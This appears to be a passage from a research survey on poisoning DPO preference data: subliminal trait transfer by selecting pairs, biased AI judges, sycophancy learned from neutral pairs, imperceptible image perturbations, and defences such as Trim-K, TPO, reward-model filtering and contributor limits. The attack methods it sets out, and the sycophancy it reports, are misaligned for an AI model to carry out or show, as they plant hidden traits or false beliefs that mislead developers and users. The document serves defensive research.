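The researchers built the interaction logs instead of collecting them from a live service, but they checked that models would produce the false text on request. GPT-5 gave it in 43% of replies, Qwen2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr in 68%, so eliciting suitable replies would not be the main obstacle to an attack.

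### Choosing among honest pairs

Someone who publishes a preference dataset can influence a model trained on it just by leaving pairs out. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) select a subset of an ordinary preference dataset without changing any text or label. Training a model on that subset with DPO gives it a trait that the pairs don't mention.

Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from a system prompt s, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The instruction describes the desired trait. A selector model then scores every pair by how much the instruction raises the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one:

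score = log(π(y⁺ | x, s) / π(y⁻ | x, s)) − log(π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x))

Suppose the trait is loving elephants and the pair is about household budgets. If the log-odds are 12.0 without the instruction and 12.3 with it, the score is the difference, 0.3. Neither answer mentions elephants, but the chosen one contains wording that becomes slightly more likely when the model is told to love elephants. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, lists the remaining steps: adjust the scores for answer length, discard the negative ones and keep the highest-scoring fraction.

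Multiplied by β, the score is the DPO margin m that the selector model would have if the instruction were its only change from the reference model. The selected pairs are therefore those whose labels an elephant-loving model already fits best, and lowering the DPO loss on them moves the uninstructed model in the same direction. Shetty (2026), one of the method's creators, states this as a theorem in the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. After DPO on the selected pairs, the model's margins correlate with those of the instructed reference model if the selector is close to the reference and log-probabilities have a particular linear structure.

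That structure represents the system prompt as one list of roughly 10,000 numbers and the prompt with its answer as another. It approximates the log-probability by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Under this approximation, each pair pushes the model in some direction, and most of these directions are almost unrelated to elephants.

A rough calculation shows how such weak signals add up. If the pushes were equally long and pointed in random directions in 10,000 dimensions, a typical push would have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the elephant direction, positive or negative. The highest-scoring tenth would average about 0.018. Over 25,000 selected pairs, the components along the elephant direction would sum to about 440 times the length of one push, while the unrelated components would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 160 times that length.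 Real pairs also share directions such as helpfulness, so the trait would not dominate training to this extent, but each pair would still need to contribute only a little to it.

In their notes for Shetty's lecture, Syla and Li (2026) explain why the effect might carry over to other models. If different models represent the same answers in similar ways, pairs selected with one model should push another in a similar direction. The experiments test this assumption.

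In those experiments, the researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score Tulu 2.5, a public dataset meant to make assistants helpful, and kept the top 10%. They tested three kinds of trait: mentioning a particular animal, answering in a foreign language, and behaving like a power-hungry ruler. They removed every pair that named the animal for the animal trait and kept only English text for the language trait. Models trained on the remaining data still showed the traits without the instruction. For example, one answer about personal finance compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same subsets also produced the traits in models with different architectures.

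### Recovering the trait from the data

Searching for an instruction that fits all the selected pairs can reveal the trait, even though reading the pairs one at a time would not. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method for this called SALVE, which freezes the model's weights and searches for the system prompt that gives the lowest DPO loss on the dataset. Because logit-linear selection keeps the pairs that the instructed model fits best, an instruction similar to the original should also give a low loss.

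SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 256 adjustable vectors and trains them on the data. These vectors fit the data well but aren't readable text, so SALVE then prompts the same model to state its system prompt in words. The answer is often generic, so SALVE builds the description sentence by sentence. It generates many candidates, measures the training loss with each one as the system prompt, and extends only the best.

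Hu and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, once for sycophancy and once for a wish to harm people. DPO on these subsets strengthened the intended trait in five models, four of them unrelated to the model that selected the pairs. Hu and colleagues then ran SALVE three times per model and dataset. A language model read each prompt that SALVE recovered and made five guesses about how training would change behaviour, and a second model judged whether any guess matched the trait.

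For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a description that made the trait easy to guess. On randomly chosen pairs, the descriptions were nearly always generic and scored close to zero. This control matters because an auditor looking for hidden traits might otherwise find them everywhere. However, the descriptions also contained invented details. One recovered sycophancy prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by unrelated remarks about carbs.

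SALVE did better on an easier task, where the data was lists of numbers written by a model told to love a particular animal. It named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven common prompt-search methods never did. It also succeeded on some datasets even though models trained on them didn't pick up the preference. So when SALVE recovers a trait from a dataset, the trained model still has to be tested to see whether it acquired that trait.

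Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden effect. They also warn that one system prompt can express much less than a full training run, so SALVE may find only the strongest effect in a dataset.

### Hidden signals without selecting pairs

A biased AI judge can produce a similar effect through labels alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen2.5-7B model continue lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, then compared five continuations of each list. The chosen answer was the continuation whose probability the instruction raised most, and the rejected answer was the one whose probability it raised least.

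After DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control's. With the labels reversed, it was 7.9 points lower. The original labels raised the preference for lions by 9.5 points, and the effect was weakest for pandas. These are small shifts on multiple-choice questions, and the judge and student were the same model. But the judge only chose between two texts, and a reader could not identify either list of random numbers as the wrong choice.

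Preference data can also carry a hidden signal that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before the model's DPO stage to 32% after it. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded giving in to a false correction.

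Much of the increase came from pairs in which the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When one model always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a text. DPO can therefore learn any consistent difference between the models, including differences unrelated to quality.

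Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of writers, the log-ratio of the writers' own sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, which is consistent with the model learning sycophancy mostly from the contrast between the two answers.

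Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of the worst pairs with a method that had worked for other behaviours, but sycophancy fell only slightly because the signal was spread across so many pairs. Logit-linear selection had worked on Tulu 2.5, but on this data its subsets made models barely more sycophantic than random subsets did. One explanation is that nearly every pair already carried the same weak signal, so selecting among them made little difference.

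An attacker could exploit this by supplying a whole dataset written by two suitable models, with the better answer chosen in each pair. The developer would see a standard recipe and correct labels.

### Correct preferences over altered images

In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) poison DPO for models that answer questions about pictures by changing images too slightly for people to notice. Text doesn't allow this, because changing a word leaves a visible difference. For example, a poisoned pair shows a blue car, asks its colour, and correctly labels "blue" as the chosen answer and "red" as the rejected one. After training, the model calls *red* cars blue in unaltered photographs.

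The attack works because a pair's gradient depends on the image as well as the text. The attacker calculates which change to the model's weights would make it call red cars blue. They then adjust the pixels of the blue-car image, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, until DPO's update on that pair points in the same direction. A person still sees a blue car correctly labeled blue, but the pair's effect on the weights is closer to that of a pair that labels a red car blue. Finally, the attacker ranks the altered pairs by estimated effect and contributes the strongest ones.

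Jian and Yang mixed these pairs with 12,283 clean ones and trained for two epochs at β = 0.1. A poison rate of 2% means about 246 added pairs, and 5% means about 614. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-2B gave the attacker's answer on new, unaltered images.

| Added pairs | Trump identified as Biden (2%) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red traffic light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, correct labels | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
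| Random alterations | 2.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Crafted alterations, pairs chosen at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Crafted alterations, best pairs (DPOison-VL) | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered images, reversed labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Random alterations of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the damage comes from how the attacker crafts the changes. Choosing the best pairs added only a few points. As the last row shows, the correctly labelled pairs did about as much harm as openly reversed labels on pictures of the target. Poisoned models still correctly described 86% to 98% of the blue cars, green lights and Biden photographs.

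Larger models were not consistently safer. At a 5% poison rate, the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model called red cars blue 86% of the time.

The clean data consisted of image descriptions and yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. Probably few of these pairs bore directly on the colour of a traffic light or the identity of a politician, so little of the clean data would have counteracted the poisoned pairs. Jian and Yang judged the alterations by image-similarity measures and by asking an AI model whether each picture had kept its meaning. This is weaker evidence than a test with human annotators looking for tampering.

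### What each attacker has to control

The attacks need different kinds of access, and each depends on something the developer does.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| User votes | Prompts and roughly 100 or more votes on one claim | Train on votes without screening the prompts |
| Logit-linear selection | Which pairs a published subset contains | Train mainly on that subset |
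| Biased AI judge | The choice between answers | Accept the judge's labels |
| Altered images | A few hundred contributed pairs | Start from weights the attacker can obtain |

Voting requires the least access, but the evidence that it works with DPO is the weakest. A real attacker would also have to get enough votes into the training set, which a provider could make harder by limiting how many it takes from one account. The attacker's prompts also tend to look odd in the logs, because they have to lead the model to a specific false claim. *LLM Hypnosis* reports that its team contacted major providers about the problem.

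Selecting pairs is easier to disguise. Developers often download filtered versions of public datasets, and a publisher can always give an innocent reason for leaving pairs out. Comparing the subset with the original would show which pairs are missing but not why. The attacker depends on the developer using the subset mostly on its own, since adding the omitted pairs back would weaken the signal.

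The image attack requires more skill and computing power. The attacker also needs the starting weights, which is realistic for open models because anyone can download them. Jian and Yang report that poisoned images can also affect models other than the one used to craft them. The attacker still has to get the pairs accepted, which is most plausible when a developer combines data from many outside contributors.

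Ordinary user votes, not a coordinated campaign, probably helped to shift GPT-4o's general manner in the update that OpenAI withdrew. The MIT results suggest that planting a specific false claim is harder than shifting a model's manner.

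## Defences against deliberate corruption and their limits

A loss that tolerates random label flips may give no protection against the same number of flips chosen by an attacker. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs, or 1%, have flipped labels. If the flips are random, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as 89.2%, and DPO's ideal margin falls only from 2.20 to 2.11. Which pairs are flipped also matters, because each flip pushes the gradient in some direction. If the pushes are equally long and unrelated, 100 of them mostly cancel, and their sum is about ten times as long as a single push. If an attacker picks 100 pairs whose pushes all point the same way, the sum is 100 times as long.

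An attacker who can edit prompts can instead add the same trigger to all 100 flipped pairs. The flip rate is then 1% across the dataset but 100% among the pairs that contain the trigger. Guarantees for random noise require a rate below 50%, so they do not cover those pairs.

Setting ε to the actual poisoning rate of 1% in cDPO or rDPO hardly helps. At the start of training, a pair's weight is 0.50 under DPO, 0.49 under cDPO and 0.51 under rDPO. cDPO limits the margin to log(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6, but at that margin the model's implied probability for the attacker's label is 99%. Only ε = 0.5 would stop cDPO from learning the flipped labels, and it would also stop cDPO from learning the honest ones.

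Methods that judge each pair by its margin can detect a poisoned label only if other pairs provide contrary evidence. No such evidence exists if the attacker's pairs praise a brand that no clean pair mentions. If the attacker uses a trigger, ordinary pairs provide some evidence at first because they teach the model to prefer harmless answers, but they don't stop it from learning the trigger as an exception. Once the model favours the attacker's answer by a margin of 2, RE-PO gives the label a 98.5% probability of being right, the same as for an honest label with that margin. PLC-DPO's warm-up period of plain DPO may give the model time to learn the exception before the correction begins.

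Yang, Xu and Lai, who designed the greedy label-flipping attack, compared random and chosen flips in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They trained a log-linear policy on 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments from SHP, using 384 fixed features from a small language model, and flipped 30% of the labels. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The top-impact attack flips the pairs whose two answers differ most in their features. The targeted attack uses the greedy search to push training towards a model that reverses what clean labels would teach. The table gives the KL divergence from a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so lower is better.

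| Method | Random flips | Top-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

rDPO knew the exact flip rate. It was the best of the ten methods in the study on random flips, and on targeted flips it ended almost four times as far from the clean model as plain DPO. Its correction pushes the model harder towards every label, which works only if the wrong labels cancel. Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels the model already fits. When the attacker's labels reinforce one another, the model fits them, and the honest labels that contradict them start to look like errors.

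### How Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K work

The same paper, from October 2026, proposes two defences that don't try to identify the flipped labels. They limit how much damage any flip could do. In a log-linear policy, flipping a pair changes the gradient by a fixed vector, so a developer can calculate the size of that change before training:

score = β · ‖ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)‖

Swapping the two answers changes the sign of the difference but not its length, so an attacker who controls only the labels can't alter the score.

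The developer chooses K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, and ranks the pairs from highest score to lowest. Trim-K deletes the top K pairs and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair at rank r, for ranks up to K, a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r) / τ). With K = 3 and τ = 2, the top three pairs have weights of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.61, and all others have a weight of 1. Soft-Trim-K approaches Trim-K as τ shrinks and plain DPO as τ grows. Both methods score and sort the pairs only once, so they need little more compute than DPO.

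Yang, Xu and Lai prove a limit on how far the gradient can stray from that of DPO on the full clean data, whichever K labels the attacker flips. With N pairs, and δ for the highest score that survives trimming, it is

error ≤ (K · δ + sum of the K deleted scores) / N + K · δ / (N − K)

The first term is the bias from deleting pairs, which exists even if nobody attacked. The second is the effect of flipped labels among the remaining pairs.

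Suppose there are 100 pairs, two with a score of 2 and 98 with a score of 0.5, and K = 2. Without a defence, an attacker can flip the two high-scoring pairs and move the average gradient by up to 4 / 100 = 0.04. With Trim-K, the attacker can flip only low-scoring pairs, which moves it by at most 1 / 98 ≈ 0.01. But the first term of the bound is (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05, so the bound is about 0.06, which is worse than the 0.04 without a defence.

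This is true in general, because the first term alone is never smaller than the worst case for undefended DPO. The formula assumes that the deleted pairs differ from the others as much as possible. If all 100 clean pairs push in the same direction, deleting the two changes the gradient by only 0.015 at the start of training, and the total of 0.025 is an improvement. Whether trimming helps therefore depends on the data and can't be determined from the theorem.

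A small gradient error can still produce a large error in the trained model if the loss is nearly flat. The distance between the attacked and clean parameters is at most the gradient error divided by the loss's minimum curvature. Regularizing with the (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖² term introduced earlier adds λ to that curvature, but it also adds a bias to the gradient of up to λ times the allowed distance from the reference model. With a gradient error of 0.025 and a curvature of 0.001, the bound is 25. Setting λ = 0.001 and allowing a distance of 10 lowers it to (0.025 + 0.01) / 0.002 = 17.5.

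### Where trimming helps and where regularization does the work

The next table shows the other results from the SHP experiment. K equals the true number of flips, which is 48,000 with an attack and zero without one.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
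| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularized Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularized Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K succeeded against top-impact flips because that attack flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. The targeted attack chooses pairs for their direction as well as their size, and only 42% of the pairs it flipped were among those deleted. Against this attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence. Regularization brought most of the improvement, lowering the figure from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming lowered it by a further 9%. WDPO, designed for a mismatch between annotators and users, did better still without any trimming.

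Regularization protects a model partly by stopping it from learning. A model that never moved from the reference would be immune to every attack. The target of the targeted attack is the mirror image of the clean model, with the reference model halfway between them. The paper reports a distance of 40.3 between the clean model and its mirror image, so the reference model is about 20.2 from the clean one. After the attack, regularized Trim-K ended 21.2 from the clean model and DPO ended 30.7 from it. By this measure, not training at all would have been slightly better than training with regularized Trim-K.

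Yang, Xu and Lai repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They compared models on only two answers per prompt, so their figures are not on the same scale as those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Regularized DPO | Trim-K | Regularized Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
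| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the data corrupted, the regularized defences did more damage than the attack. They began to help at about 10% corruption on SHP and between 10% and 20% on the other two datasets. Trimming alone never clearly beat DPO. Most of the poisoning attacks described earlier corrupt 5% of the data or less, although many use triggers, which these experiments don't include.

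The guarantee no longer applies if K is lower than the true number of flips, but setting K too high discards good data. With K = 48,000 and no attack, Trim-K ended at 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K at 0.007. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, raising the assumed share from 0% to 32% made unregularized Trim-K steadily worse on HH-RLHF, from 0.082 to 0.110, while the regularized version stayed between 0.063 and 0.064. The researchers also chose K by comparing each model with the clean one on held-out pairs, which a real developer could not do because they have no clean model. This procedure gave K = 0 for unregularized Trim-K in eight of nine runs.

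None of these experiments involved fine-tuning a language model. The closest used a network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features. With 30% of labels flipped, regularized Trim-K's result was 0.115, compared with 0.141 for regularized DPO. In a network, the scores change during training, and recalculating them every 500 steps lowered Trim-K's result from 0.115 to 0.106.

### TPO under random and margin-based flips

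Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, propose a loss that prepares for changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts and the preferences. For their poisoning tests they switched on only the part that deals with preferences. It assumes that an adversary may reverse each label with a probability of up to ρ. By the identity L(−m) = L(m) + m, reversing a label with probability q adds q · m to the average loss. The adversary gains from this only when m is positive, so the worst case is

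TPO loss = L(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

For positive margins, the TPO loss is the cDPO loss with ε = ρ, and for ρ below one half it has the same ideal margin, log((1 − ρ) / ρ). For negative margins, it is plain DPO. At ρ = 0.1, a label that contradicts the model by a margin of 2 keeps its full DPO weight of 0.88, while one that agrees by the same margin has a weight of 0.02. The contradicting label has 46 times the weight of the agreeing one, compared with 41 times under cDPO and seven times under DPO. Like cDPO, TPO limits how confident the model can become in a label, but it doesn't reduce the influence of labels that look wrong.

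Jian and Yang ran their tests on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using preference pairs built from short social-media texts and labelled by a reward model for emotions. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, either at random or starting with the pairs that had the largest reward gap, and measured accuracy on clean test pairs. They report the results as curves without exact figures. Every method got worse as more labels were flipped. Under random flips, rDPO was best, and TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. Under margin-based flips, Dr. DPO did well at low rates, but TPO did best at higher ones.

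The researchers suggest that TPO's limit on large margins explains its lead. cDPO has the same limit but wasn't among the baselines, so the tests don't show whether TPO offers more than ordinary label smoothing. The researchers tuned each method on a validation set with clean labels, and the largest ε they tried for rDPO was 0.2, half the highest flip rate. They measured only accuracy, not how the attacks affected the text the model writes.

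### Checking labels with an outside reward model

A reward model trained on other data has not learned the attacker's trigger, so it can detect reversed labels that the model being trained has already fit. In Yeh and Li's cleaning benchmark, removing pairs where most of the six outside reward models disagreed with the label improved results for both DPO and rDPO on all four datasets, so a noise-corrected loss doesn't make cleaning redundant.

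The results depended heavily on the removal rule. Removing only the pairs that all six models opposed lowered the score on three of the four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score was 6.32 without cleaning, 8.48 with the majority rule and 3.27 with the unanimous rule. The benchmark contains no planted attacks. Because nobody knows the correct labels, Yeh and Li also could not measure how many bad labels each rule caught or how many good ones it removed.

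In Rando and Tramèr's study, a clean reward model agreed with 73% of the harmlessness labels. Suppose an outside model does the same, and a trigger attack has reversed 212 of 42,537 labels. As a rough estimate, the model would flag 155 of the reversed pairs and 11,400 honest ones, so little more than 1% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. Deleting all the flagged pairs would leave about 57 poisoned ones, a share low enough to have had little effect in the DPO experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, but it would also remove more than a quarter of the dataset.

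Grouping pairs by the phrases they contain should work much better. The outside model's preferences would normally match about 155 of any 212 labels, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Among the 212 pairs with the trigger, they would match only about 57. That is 15 standard deviations too few, so the phrase would stand out even in a search through many thousands of others. This calculation assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase and that its labels are reversed. An attacker can avoid detection by using a style or a subject as the trigger, or through a clean-label attack, which leaves no wrong labels to find, such as planting a brand name in an answer that really is better.

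The outside model can also be compromised. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) warns that public repositories could distribute reward models with backdoors that silently invert preferences when a trigger appears. It proposes detecting and correcting such faults with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. *SAFER* also uses sparse autoencoders, to find and refine the preference annotations that matter most for safety.

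### Looking for unusual or influential pairs

Anomaly detection relies on poisoned pairs looking different from clean ones. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested this on poisoned preference data for image generators. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, the best detector caught only 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. A detector based on the reward gap between the two images caught 4.5%, slightly fewer than random selection would. With 100 poisoned pairs among 10,000, the best detector would find about nine and wrongly flag 495 clean ones.

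Baumgärtner and colleagues found that filtering did not work on text preferences because the poisoned ones were too hard to detect. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data worked better, but DPO has no such separation because it trains directly on the preference pairs. *DPOison-VL*, a study of poisoned images, tested distortion, compression and three filters based on features from standard image encoders. It reports that the filters did not reliably separate poisoned samples from clean ones, and concludes that conventional preprocessing gives limited protection.

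Another approach uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a small trusted dataset would change if one training pair counted slightly more. A pair that would raise this loss is suspect. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this approach on reward models trained on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. They simulated biased annotators by flipping 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones.

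The method ranked a biased pair above an unbiased one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery. The other scoring methods reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The method also caught more biased pairs than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same rate of false alarms. The calculation took about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs.

It also found errors in the original, unflipped data. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, 13 were mislabelled. Flipping all 100 suspicious labels would therefore have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong.

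The trusted dataset has to suit the problem being looked for. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better answer was short. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but the 80% figure fell to 62% when the examples came from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic's data.

A hidden trigger is a harder case, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the trusted set. What the model has learned about the trigger then doesn't affect the loss on that set. The model also fits the poisoned labels well by the end of training, so their gradients are small. For both reasons, the measured influence of the poisoned labels may be close to zero.

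### Limiting what one contributor can supply

Limiting how many pairs each person can contribute works without having to detect poisoned pairs. Early in Anthropic's data collection, about 20 people supplied 80% of the comparisons, an average of 4% each. In the harmlessness data, 4% is about 1,700 pairs, as many as the backdoor attack on Llama 2 needed when the pairs were chosen at random. With a limit of 50 pairs per person, the same attack would take 34 accounts, though an attacker who could select the most effective pairs would need only five.

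The limit per person should be a fixed number of pairs, not a share of the dataset, because the number of examples needed to implant a trigger seems to grow little, if at all, with the amount of clean data. Such a limit is expensive, since collecting 42,537 pairs at 50 per person requires about 850 people. It also depends on identity checks, because one person can open many accounts. The case for it rests on arithmetic, since none of the evaluations above tested such a limit.

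Estimating each annotator's reliability is a poor defence against deliberate corruption. An annotator who labels 2,000 pairs and reverses the labels on 100 that contain a trigger still labels 95% of them honestly, and so will look reliable.

Contributor limits don't protect against an AI judge that labels the whole dataset or a publisher who edits the file. Developers who download public data usually can't apply these limits, because the standard format doesn't record who made each choice.

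### Testing and retraining the finished model

Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, as PoisonBench showed, so test prompts have to include the trigger or something close to it. Backdoors are easier to find this way when the model has generalized from the trigger to similar inputs, as Llama-3-8B did with dates, so varying the dates, names and subjects in test prompts may expose some of them. Searching the training data for a hidden instruction, as SALVE does, can suggest what to test for.

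Even if a developer suspects poisoning, further training on clean data may not remove its effects. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the reasoning examples used to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran DPO for two epochs on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The attack worked less often afterwards, but still more than half the time, and the model got worse at ordinary benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the new pairs conflicted with everything the model had learned from the poisoned examples, useful or not, and that removing only the harmful part would require specially designed preference data.

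If the harm depends on a trigger, training on clean pairs that lack the trigger may leave the backdoor intact. More clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as in the experiment where lists of numbers taught a model to answer in German. Techniques for erasing a particular concept have a similar limitation. *The Alignment Illusion* points out that the developer must first identify the concept or trigger, and that erasing it may lower output quality.

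If a developer can identify the suspect data, a more reliable option is to discard the poisoned model, delete that data and train again from the reference model, which DPO never changes. This requires another DPO run, and it removes the attack only if the deleted data included all the poisoned pairs and the attacker did not also corrupt the earlier fine-tuning.
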